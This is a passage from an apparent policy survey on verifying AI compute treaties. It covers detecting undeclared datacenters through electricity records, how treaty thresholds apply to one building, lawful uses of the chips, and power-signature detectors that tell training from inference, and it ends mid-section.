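Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can, if the verifier can get them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers groups of 16 H100s, the smallest size that Scher and colleagues would regulate. Including cooling, such a group draws about 26 kW, as much as about twenty American households. It draws this power around the clock, while most businesses use far less at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a load nearly as flat as a training cluster's in a typical month.

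Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than Parshall, and think a 100 kW load would go unnoticed among millions of commercial customers. They differ partly because Parshall assumes a government that trusts its own meters and can send inspectors to thousands of addresses, while Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a state that won't cooperate.

Even with good meters, false alarms are a problem. Parshall tried a deliberately simple test that flags any customer whose monthly use rises by a fifth and stays up for six months. With no AI chips added, it flagged 17 of 804 meters, a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent. If that rate held for the 1.22 million American accounts that use at least as much power as a 16-chip group, the test would flag about 26,000 innocent customers. It also missed an estimated 17 to 26 percent of chip additions among customers whose normal load was one to five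 times that of the added chips. The data came from a few sites, mostly campuses. Better tests should make fewer errors, but nobody has yet measured their error rates when used to screen customers.

An operator can also run the chips on the same electricity meter as a larger business. Parshall assumes that the business can mask an extra load of up to a fifth of its own electricity use, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips but only around fifty could hide 20,000. Those fifty are all in well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

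A state could also keep a datacenter off the grid. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

### One building under four sets of rules

Suppose that a verifier has counted the fans on an undeclared datacenter and estimates that it holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips have a combined peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s. Training never reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Parshall assumes that they achieve 40 percent of it, a share known as utilisation, which gives

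10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Dividing a treaty's threshold by this speed gives the time the building would need to reach the threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 8 years.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from four published proposals: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The times below are for the 10,000-chip building.

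| Proposal | Ban on training above | Time to reach it | Licence or monitoring above | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 10^22 FLOP | 42 minutes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | none given | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |

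Under the first rule, the building is an immediate danger because its operator could complete a banned training run in about three days. The same draft also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP, a threshold the building could reach in about seven hours. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the building by itself is only a slight danger.

Eight years is also longer than anyone would sensibly wait. A training run is not worth starting if a run started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. Parshall estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, and about two years under a treaty that had slowed progress. But four such buildings working together could reach 10^27 in two years, so the verifier would still want to know whether there were others.

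The choice of rule matters more than the uncertainty in the chip count. The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand, while an error of a factor of 1.4 in the chip count turns three days into two or four. Number format has a larger effect than that error. According to Epoch AI, most leading training runs use 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast, and this would halve all the times in the table. (Parshall uses the 8-bit speed, and so calculates that only 20,000 H100s are needed for 10^27 FLOP in two years.)

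Two of the proposals also limit speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, which is this building's peak, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. Both would require a licence well below the building's speed, at 10^17 FLOP/s for Miotti and colleagues and 10^18 for Aguirre. A count of fans is much better evidence that a building breaks a speed limit, because such a limit restricts what the machines can do.

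Outside evidence is more useful for showing that a site has stayed within a limit on total training than for showing that it has exceeded one. If thermal images show that the building started up 90 days ago, it has done at most about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, so it cannot have completed a 10^27 FLOP run on its own. Under the strictest ban, those 90 days would have been enough for about thirty prohibited runs, but the operator could have spent them serving customers instead. Size and running time set an upper limit on how much computing a site did, but give little indication of how much of that capacity went into training.

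### Does hiding the site make it suspicious?

One reasonable objection to this caution is that innocent operators should rarely have a datacenter that is both very large and deliberately hidden, even though large datacenters are common and undeclared ones may be too. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, even a 10 MW site costs about $300 million, so its operator is unlikely to have simply forgotten to declare it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also notes that the huge chillers such sites need are difficult to conceal, so an operator who goes to the trouble of hiding them presumably has a reason.

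Suppose, for illustration, that the parties to a treaty have 1,000 large datacenters, that five of these sites do prohibited training, and that all five are undeclared. If 1 percent of the innocent sites, or about ten, are also undeclared, an undeclared site has about a one in three chance of being a violator, compared with one in 200 for a large site picked at random. That increase is easily enough to justify an inspection. But innocent operators also have reasons for secrecy, and if 5 percent of their sites are undeclared, the chance falls to about one in eleven.

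Developers routinely buy land without saying who they are, for commercial reasons. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes a family who agreed to sell their property for $60,000 an acre, then learned from neighbours that it was for a datacenter and asked to be released from the contract and its confidentiality clause.

A government may also hesitate to give any international body a list of datacenter addresses because it fears attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes attacks that damaged facilities of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence work.

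A third worry is espionage, because a stolen copy of a model's parameters works as well as the original. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that companies from rival countries may rent racks inches apart in the same building. An operator with a valuable model might well prefer a separate site that few people know about.

These motives explain secrecy towards the public and enemies better than secrecy towards a verifier. If a treaty lets a party declare a site in confidence, a company can comply and still keep its name from the public, so it has much less commercial reason to hide the site from the verifier. Fear of attack or theft remains a reason to the extent that the party expects the verifier's files to leak. A verifier should therefore give little weight to fences, guards and shell companies, and more to a refusal to declare the site even confidentially.

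Heavy security is a particularly poor sign of training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built inference sites that would protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments, for uses such as national security and emergency response. From outside, such a site might look just like a secret training centre.

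## Permitted work that runs on the same machines

A verifier that finds an undeclared datacenter full of AI chips will ask the operator what the chips are for, and the operator has at least six lawful answers. The chips may be serving a model to paying customers, running one for the operator's own staff or government, choosing posts and advertisements for a social network, or simulating the weather. They may also be training a model small enough for the treaty to allow, or sitting idle until needed. A verifier can test each answer, but a datacenter can do several jobs at once, so confirming what some of the chips are doing doesn't show what the rest are doing.

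### Why the same equipment suits them all

The same chips can train an AI model, run it for users, or compute a weather forecast. In its guide *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that because the chips have so many uses, other states need a way to check any claim that they are used only for inference.

Training and inference can also use the same racks. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so for both kinds of work operators spread it over dozens of chips, sometimes a few hundred, connected by very fast links.

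Training and inference differ in how much data they send between groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model. In training, each group processes its own examples, then must share the corrections it calculated, called gradients, with the other groups before the next step. In inference, each group answers its own queries without exchanging data with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two linked machines with two chips each. Training sent about 1 GB a second and inference about 10 kB a second, roughly 100,000 times less.

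They also made a rough estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each training step produces about 1.3 terabytes of gradients, so ten-second steps would create traffic on the order of 10^11 bytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions in text needs only about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second.

An inspector who found only slow links between groups of machines would have good reason to doubt that the site had trained a large model in the ordinary way. Fast links are much weaker evidence that it had, because standard AI clusters include them whether or not the operator plans to train anything, and large simulations need them too. The cables are indoors, so a verifier can learn about them only after getting inside.

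| Explanation | What a verifier should find if it is true | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Bills, customers who confirm them, outside traffic, often a dip at night | Whether the billed work accounts for all the chips |
| Inference for staff or government | A finished model of known origin, user accounts | Who the users are, if their work is secret |
| Recommendations and advertising | Requests from a real platform, a steady inflow of clicks and views | How much of the training on site is for the platform |
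| Scientific simulation | High-precision arithmetic, a queue of projects, published results | Secret research, and science that itself uses AI |
| Training below the threshold | A job schedule with many separate runs, each ending in its own model | Whether several runs are stages of one |
| Spare capacity | Low power use, a cool roof | What the chips did earlier |

### Customers and their bills

A commercial AI service leaves evidence outside the datacenter. A verifier can ask for invoices, then call some of the customers to confirm that they exist and paid. A shell company can forge invoices, but inventing thousands of unconnected customers is much harder. The verifier could also open an account, send a question, and have the operator show it arriving at the site.

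These checks would show that the site serves customers, but leave open how many of its chips do so. For that, the verifier has to compare the work billed with the work the site could have done. AI services usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word, and as a rule of thumb a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. With 100 billion parameters in use, a token costs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The 10,000-chip building in the earlier example, working at 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, could then process

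4 × 10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^7 tokens a second,

or about 1.7 trillion a day. If the invoices cover only half a trillion, about 70 percent of the capacity is missing from the accounts. Unfortunately, much of that gap could be innocent. Chips that write text spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory, so inference often runs well below the 40 percent utilisation that the estimate assumes. The comparison is most useful when the gap is enormous.

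Traffic on the outside connection is a weak test for prohibited training, because even a large text service sends little data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that existing hardware produces about 10,000 tokens a second per chip or less, and they allow two bytes per token. At that rate, the whole building would send about 200 MB a second, a small part of what one modern optical fibre can carry. A low-capacity connection therefore does not rule out a large text service. Image generation needs more data per request, and in their tests it peaked at about 700 kB a second with one request every two seconds. Video needed a lower data rate than images because each clip took so long to compute.

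A low-bandwidth internet connection does not rule out training either. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes, which someone can carry in on a few disks. Heavy traffic to many unrelated addresses is good evidence that the site has customers, but the verifier can infer very little from light traffic.

The time of day is similar. People ask fewer questions while they are asleep, so a site that serves one region should be quieter at night, in both its traffic and its use of power. A regular dip is hard to explain if a single training run fills the site. But a steady load has many lawful causes, such as customers in several time zones, software agents that work all night, or discounted jobs that the operator saves for quiet hours. An operator with expensive chips also has every reason to fill the dip with training, which may itself be lawful. (Faster electrical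 measurements can pick up finer differences than a daily cycle.)

### Users the operator will not name

Inference for the operator's own staff, or for a government, is the hardest explanation to test from outside. Like secret training, it would involve no paying customers, no invoices and little traffic. Observing all three therefore gives a likelihood ratio close to one and does little to distinguish between them. The secure inference sites that RAND recommends for national security would show the same pattern.

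The number of staff is a poor guide to how many chips permitted work could use. A few hundred engineers could keep 10,000 chips busy with AI agents that write and test code around the clock, though not by typing questions themselves.

Inspectors can learn more from the model itself. An operator who does only inference must have got a finished model from somewhere. If inspectors can confirm that the parameters on the chips are those of a published model, or of one that a party declared elsewhere, the claim that the operator does only inference becomes much more believable. If nobody has seen the model before, somebody trained it without the verifier's knowledge, and the verifier still has to find out where and when. A defence ministry may refuse to give foreigners any access to its models. This is weak evidence of training, because the ministry would probably refuse whether or not it was training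 models there.

### Feeds, forecasts and small training runs

Social networks and online shops use AI models to predict which post, product or advertisement a person will click. The operator of a datacenter running these models should be able to show incoming requests from a platform the public uses and a constant flow of records of what people clicked. A verifier can trace a sample of requests from the platform to the datacenter.

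Companies keep retraining recommendation models as tastes change, so finding training at the site would not refute the explanation that it is used for recommendations. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts AI for specific applications, and a recommendation model might well qualify, but the verifier would have to examine what the training produced. Verification is harder still because some of the companies with the largest advertising businesses also build leading AI models.

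Scientific simulation is easier to distinguish from AI training. A simulation of the weather or of a molecule can run for millions of steps, and rounding errors build up, so many such programs store each number in 64 bits. AI training needs much less precision and mostly uses 16 bits or 8. An H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed, and some newer AI chips have very little hardware for it. If most of the chips' work is in 64-bit arithmetic, they are almost certainly not training a large model. If hardly any of it is, the operator's claim to run a simulation centre looks doubtful but could still be true, because scientists run some simulations at lower precision and increasingly replace others with AI models.

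A scientific computing centre also tends to have many users. Its job schedule should list dozens or hundreds of projects that queue for a share of the machine, and its users should have published papers. A project that holds most of the chips for three months would stand out, but it might be a long climate simulation. Papers are limited evidence, because a weapons laboratory publishes little and a paper does not prove that its authors used this particular machine.

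An operator may also admit to training but say that every run was below the threshold. How believable this is depends largely on the treaty. Under the strictest draft, the 10,000-chip building needs approval for any run that uses all its chips for more than 42 minutes. The operator of an undeclared site would have to claim that no run ever did so, or admit to training without approval. Under the looser limits on total training, the explanation is quite plausible, because the whole building could work on one run for up to 29 days before it needed a licence.

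The schedule should then show separate runs, each starting from fresh parameters and ending in its own model. A verifier has to check the starting parameters, because ten runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, each under a limit of 10^24, could together train a single model if each continued from the parameters the previous one produced. Scher and colleagues' lower limit for further training of an existing model covers this case. Inspectors also need a way to tell whether the schedule is accurate, which is a separate problem.

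Spare capacity is the easiest claim to disprove because idle chips draw little power, so a warm roof and a large electricity bill contradict it. A cool roof supports the claim only at the time of observation. Some idleness is normal, since operators keep reserve machines, repair broken ones and take time to start up new racks. A new hall might be idle for months. After a year, it would be odd to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment switched off unless the owner was keeping it ready for something.

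### How AI companies divide their computation

It would help to know what share of their chips companies ordinarily devote to each use, because that would show which explanations to expect. Public information is poor. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish a breakdown every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Their sample disclosure uses illustrative numbers, not measurements:

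| Use | Share of computation |
|---|---|
| Research and development that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In a second example, a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20 percent of its compute to work on more capable models and 51 percent to serve customers.

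*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, by the Oxford researcher Ord, describes major AI companies as already starting to use more computation to serve customers than to train models. This does not necessarily conflict with the sample disclosure, because research and development includes much more than training the released model. Dean and Larsen also count experiments with new methods, producing and filtering training data, and the inference that supports this work. A company could easily use more computation for customers than for its final training runs and still use most of its computation for research.

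Neither source supports a confident assumption about what a newly found site is doing. Even when no one suspects cheating, it may be wrong to assume that a typical company datacenter is probably just serving customers. Training may not be the likely use either, because much of the research does not consist of training runs.

Some proposals would make the division itself a rule. In a summary of an interview about a plan to slow AI development, Rodriguez and Cox mention a requirement that companies use 80 percent of their computation for customers and 20 percent for research and development. Because this limits the share of computation rather than the amount, a company with a million H100-equivalents that kept to its 20 percent could, at 40 percent utilisation, still complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya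 argues that total training computation and the ratio of training to inference are both too coarse to show compliance with rules on which models a party may run and for what purposes. Cankaya would record enough about each piece of work to identify it individually.

### When inference is part of training

Training and inference use the same chips, and in current AI development they are often parts of one process.

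Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The developer gives a model many tasks, such as programming problems, and lets it attempt each one many times. These attempts, which developers call rollouts, are ordinary inference. A program or another model scores them. The training system then changes the parameters to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely and sends the new parameters back to the machines that make the attempts, and the cycle repeats. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) explains that developers use separate systems for inference and training in this process, and that a mismatch between the two can make it unstable or cause it to collapse.

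Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating and scoring attempts, according to Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. If another site updates the model's parameters, a datacenter might therefore spend months on a banned training programme, and its operator could truthfully say that the chips did only inference.

The choice of what to count can also change the measured size of a run. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of it goes to attempts and scoring. If the treaty counts only the computation that changes parameters, the run measures 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would then let the developer's actual total reach 5 × 10^25. Drafters can prevent this by counting the attempts too, but the verifier then has to work out which inference belonged to which run.

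This mattered less when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Ord estimated that companies could increase it by a factor of 10 or 100 before they doubled the total computation used to train a model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and suggests that the rate then fell. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for policy depend on whether the new inference serves outside users or goes into a more complex training programme inside the company.

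Even that distinction is not always clear. A model can write the examples from which its successor learns, and a company can also train on its customers' conversations, which is why Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure has a separate line for them. When a customer asks for help with a program and the company later trains on the exchange, the same computation has served a customer and produced training data. Nobody could tell this from the chips at the time of the exchange, and the company might not have decided yet whether to train on it. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record whether each piece of customer inference feeds into training.

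The work of AI research agents looks even less like training, and may matter more. An agent that reads papers, proposes a better training method and writes the code for it uses only inference. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of such automated research through international coordination. Under a treaty that counts only training computation, the agents' work would be lawful no matter how much it advanced the next model. A treaty can instead restrict the research directly. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would cover improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, as well as training methods that spread the work over many places. Proving a violation would then require evidence of what the agents were working on, which a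 count of operations cannot provide.

### Should a treaty allow only inference?

Several people who work on verification want to start with a rule that known chips may only do inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach, in which checks would confirm that the chips run only permitted models. The alternative is to let some training continue and check that it stays within limits, which Lui considers arguably harder technically.

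A ban on all training is attractive because the verifier no longer has to measure how large a run was or determine whether ten small runs were really one. It also simplifies two of the six lawful explanations, since training below the threshold is no longer allowed and a recommendation system may run but not retrain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the split between training and inference among the things that verifiers could check now or in the near future. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "only inference and not training" as one of its first examples of a claim that verification could make provable.

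Physically limiting the connections between chips can also enforce the rule. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and an outside connection that can carry text but is far too slow for gradients. The verifier would need to inspect and monitor the hardware, but would not need to see any code. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a small version with only four chips. They found that a limit of 1 MB a second prevented their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, while text, image and video generation stayed below it. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so the limit needs an exception for that. They also tried a training method designed to communicate rarely, which cut the data sent between machines from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They report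 that the limit still worked, but name further progress in such methods as the main threat to the idea.

The economic argument may be the strongest. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacenters down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Workable checks would let the datacenters run again. Governments and companies are more likely to accept a pause that leaves existing services running because it costs them much less.

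Lui objects to putting most of the technical and political effort into inference checks, but does not call them useless or want everyone to switch to checking training. The blurred cases are a good reason to share this concern. An inference-only rule depends entirely on the distinction between training and inference, while more of the work that improves models is shifting to inference. The rule would still constrain reinforcement learning if no hidden chips were available to update the model's parameters. Research agents would remain free to develop better methods for use after the pause.

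One response is to draw the line according to who receives the output. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their computation on inference, with a minimum share for outside users. Rollouts and in-house research agents would not count towards that minimum. This rule is closer to what the drafters care about, but it is harder to enforce with a limit on cables, because replies to customers and replies to in-house researchers are the same kind of traffic. The verifier would again have to rely on invoices and user accounts.

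An article in AI Frontiers proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, a method that depends less on the line between training and inference. It would give American and Chinese inspectors access to companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. With that access, they could investigate what the inference was for. This is a lot to ask of companies and governments that guard their secrets, but the article argues that political will is the real obstacle.

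Starting with inference-only rules seems sensible, provided that the treaty also restricts research and specifies how it counts rollouts. At an undeclared site, these rules would help by making even a small amount of training an offence. But the cable limits work only if someone installs them before the chips start running, which nobody will have done at a datacenter the verifier did not know about. Until the operator lets the verifier in, the verifier may have little to measure except the site's electricity use.

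## Telling training from inference by electrical measurements

When many chips train one model, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, often about once a second. The chips compute at nearly full power, pause together to exchange gradients, then repeat. Inference seldom produces this rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times, so peaks in power use from some requests coincide with dips from others. A verifier with a suitable power meter can therefore look for training without seeing the operator's code, data or model.

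*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, reports that an H100's power use falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds when the chip stops computing to communicate. Its example is a training job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes the same effect on a working cluster. When one job uses most of the chips, the swings in their power use add up to one large swing for the whole datacenter, which can endanger the electricity grid.

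At least one electricity company has recorded the rhythm of AI training, apparently without looking for it. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of research on datacenters' power use, mentions a year of fast grid measurements by the American utility Dominion that showed a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one swing every two and a half seconds. People first mistook it for a grid stability problem. The pace varies a good deal between jobs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on H100s in which power use swung anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds.

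### Following a rhythm that drifts

The pace also changes during a job. Each training step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested network link slows the whole job, sometimes for hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a detector that follows the changes. They borrowed the method, called Viterbi tracking, from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works on five minutes of meter readings at a time:

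1. Subtract the average power and cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long and starting 8 seconds after the one before.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, is 0 for a frequency of middling strength and 2.3 for one that is ten times as strong.
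4. Choose one frequency in every frame, so that the choices form a path through the five minutes. Add up L along the path and subtract a penalty for each change of frequency.
5. Find the path with the highest total and divide that total by the number of frames.

As a formula, the score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here N is the number of frames, k_j is the index of the frequency chosen in frame j, and "max" means the highest value over all possible paths. The penalty λ is 1 for each step to a neighbouring frequency, 0.0625 Hz away. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the computer avoids trying them all by keeping only the best path so far to each frequency in each frame.

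Suppose the rhythm is ten times as strong as its surroundings and moves up one step between two frames. A path that follows it incurs a penalty of 1 and then gains 2.3 in every later frame. A path that stays at the old frequency avoids the penalty but gains roughly nothing from then on, so the best path follows the rhythm. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random. The score stays low because a path either incurs large penalties by following the peaks or gains less from weaker ones.

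The detector reports training when V exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set at about 0.91. Only 1 percent of their simulated recordings without a main training job exceeded that value. One of their inference examples scored 0.73.

### A simulated datacenter

All the power readings in this test came from a simulation. Its model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which Ko and Zhu wrote to study the effect of such jobs on the grid. In the model, a job repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, computes for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and draws about 30 percent less power for the rest. Ko and Zhu took these figures from published studies because no measurements from the newest datacenters were public. Kimpson and colleagues added the slow drift and wrote their own model of inference, which they have not checked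 against measurements.

In each simulated recording, one main job had 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power, and eight small training and tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector caught every main training job with moderate drift and 96 percent of those with the most extreme drift. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. An idealised test, which used the average pattern of each kind of job, caught them all, so the detector comes close to the best possible result in this simulation.

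An alarm was at least 96 times as likely during training as during simulated inference. This likelihood ratio is very high, but it applies only when choosing between those two explanations.

The meter can be fairly ordinary as long as it is fast. Two readings a second were enough, but detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second. Each reading also has to average the power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32 percent when readings averaged over a full second, because that nearly erases a once-a-second swing. Monthly electricity totals can help a verifier find a site, but they are far too infrequent to tell training from inference.

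### Measurements on real chips

The experiments that took measurements did so much closer to the chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, at about ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. From labelled examples, they built a classifier that sorts recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on AI models that were not among its examples, while labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with 1/256 as many readings per second.

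A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier relied instead on a dip in power use at the end of each training step. The dip occurs while the chip updates the parameters, which it never does during inference. During the update, it spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory rather than multiplying them. One weakness of the experiment is that its inference consisted only of reading prompts, whereas a real service also spends a lot of time writing answers, which loads the chip differently.

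In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used no probe. Once a second, they read nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They made about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, some with eight chips working together. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. It also worked well on types of chip that they had left out of its training data.

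Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, so Rahman and Tajdari argue that power is a particularly useful clue. But a verifier who doesn't know how much text the chips processed cannot use this ratio directly. Their results also depend on unaltered counter readings. The operator's own software reads the counters, so a verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware to be sure that nobody had changed the numbers, and Rahman and Tajdari name this hardware as the next problem to solve.

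Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip's current matched the work its operator had declared. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The monitoring program learned the patterns of three permitted activities (reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle) without any examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson placed bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside periods of declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that counted in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

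This approach needs good recordings of everything the operator is permitted to do. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Another incomplete set of recordings caused a less obvious failure, in which the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on permitted work either. A verifier can discover such a fault by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. The recordings should also cover several days. A monitor using patterns learned from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

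| Study | Simulated or measured | Source of the readings | Main result | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated datacenter | Meter on the site's supply | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | A training-like rhythm |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured on one chip | Probe on the chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | A pattern like the training examples |
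| Rahman and Tajdari | Measured on one to eight chips | The chip's own counters | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false alarms | A pattern like the training examples |
| Kimpson | Measured on one chip | Probe on the chip's power cables | All 188 bursts caught, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Work that nobody declared |

A classifier that is accurate in one laboratory may not be accurate elsewhere. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all of the permitted prompt reading as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of it that way. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which result each would give.

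Nobody has tried the site-wide detector on a real datacenter. Measuring a single chip is a poor substitute because its training rhythm is so faint. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4 percent. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure several chips with an external meter but do not have the equipment. Operators can also weaken all these signals, though doing so usually slows the work or requires extra computation.

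### What the false alarms add up to

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window produces a lot of false alarms. A day has 288 periods of five minutes, so an innocent datacenter would set off the detector about

288 × 0.01 = 2.9

times a day, or roughly a thousand times a year. Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours also comes to about a thousand a year (8,760 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 995), and that is for a single chip.

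Kimpson's yearly figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. That alarm came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the test day's 8.8 hours. The less than half an hour of declared inference produced no false alarms, but it was too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour during inference, or some 55,000 a year.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the windows that contained no training. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at that rate a chip that did no training would produce about 88 false alarms a day, and a site with 10,000 such chips would produce nearly 900,000. No sensible verifier would act on single windows. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the verifier can also raise the threshold, though it would then miss more training.

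Pooling many windows before raising an alarm works much better, because chance false alarms should be scattered while a training run keeps producing high scores. A site doing no training should have about three flagged windows a day. Even if a training run's rhythm were so faint that the detector flagged only one window in ten, it would flag about 29 in a day, which would hardly ever happen by chance. Kimpson's monitor already does some pooling, raising an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong.

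Kimpson and colleagues have a more refined test that lets the verifier stop at any time. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated innocent windows and calculate

p = (1 + number of innocent scores at least as high) ÷ 5,001.

The test converts each window's p-value, p, into a weight, e = 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiplies the weights together as the windows come in. A typical innocent window has a p of about 0.5 and a weight of about 0.7, which shrinks the product. A window with a p of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5. The test raises an alarm once the product exceeds 1,000, which would take five such windows in a row.

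For an innocent site, the weights average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms. If the verifier restarted the test each morning, that rate would mean about one false alarm every two years at each site, or one or two a day across 1,000 large datacenters. The verifier could manage to ask sites about that many alarms, but it would be far too many to treat as accusations.

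### Other causes of the same rhythm

Pooling windows removes only the errors that vary from one window to the next. If a piece of equipment or a permitted job has a steady rhythm, every window gets a high score, and the product of the scores grows just as it would for a banned training run.

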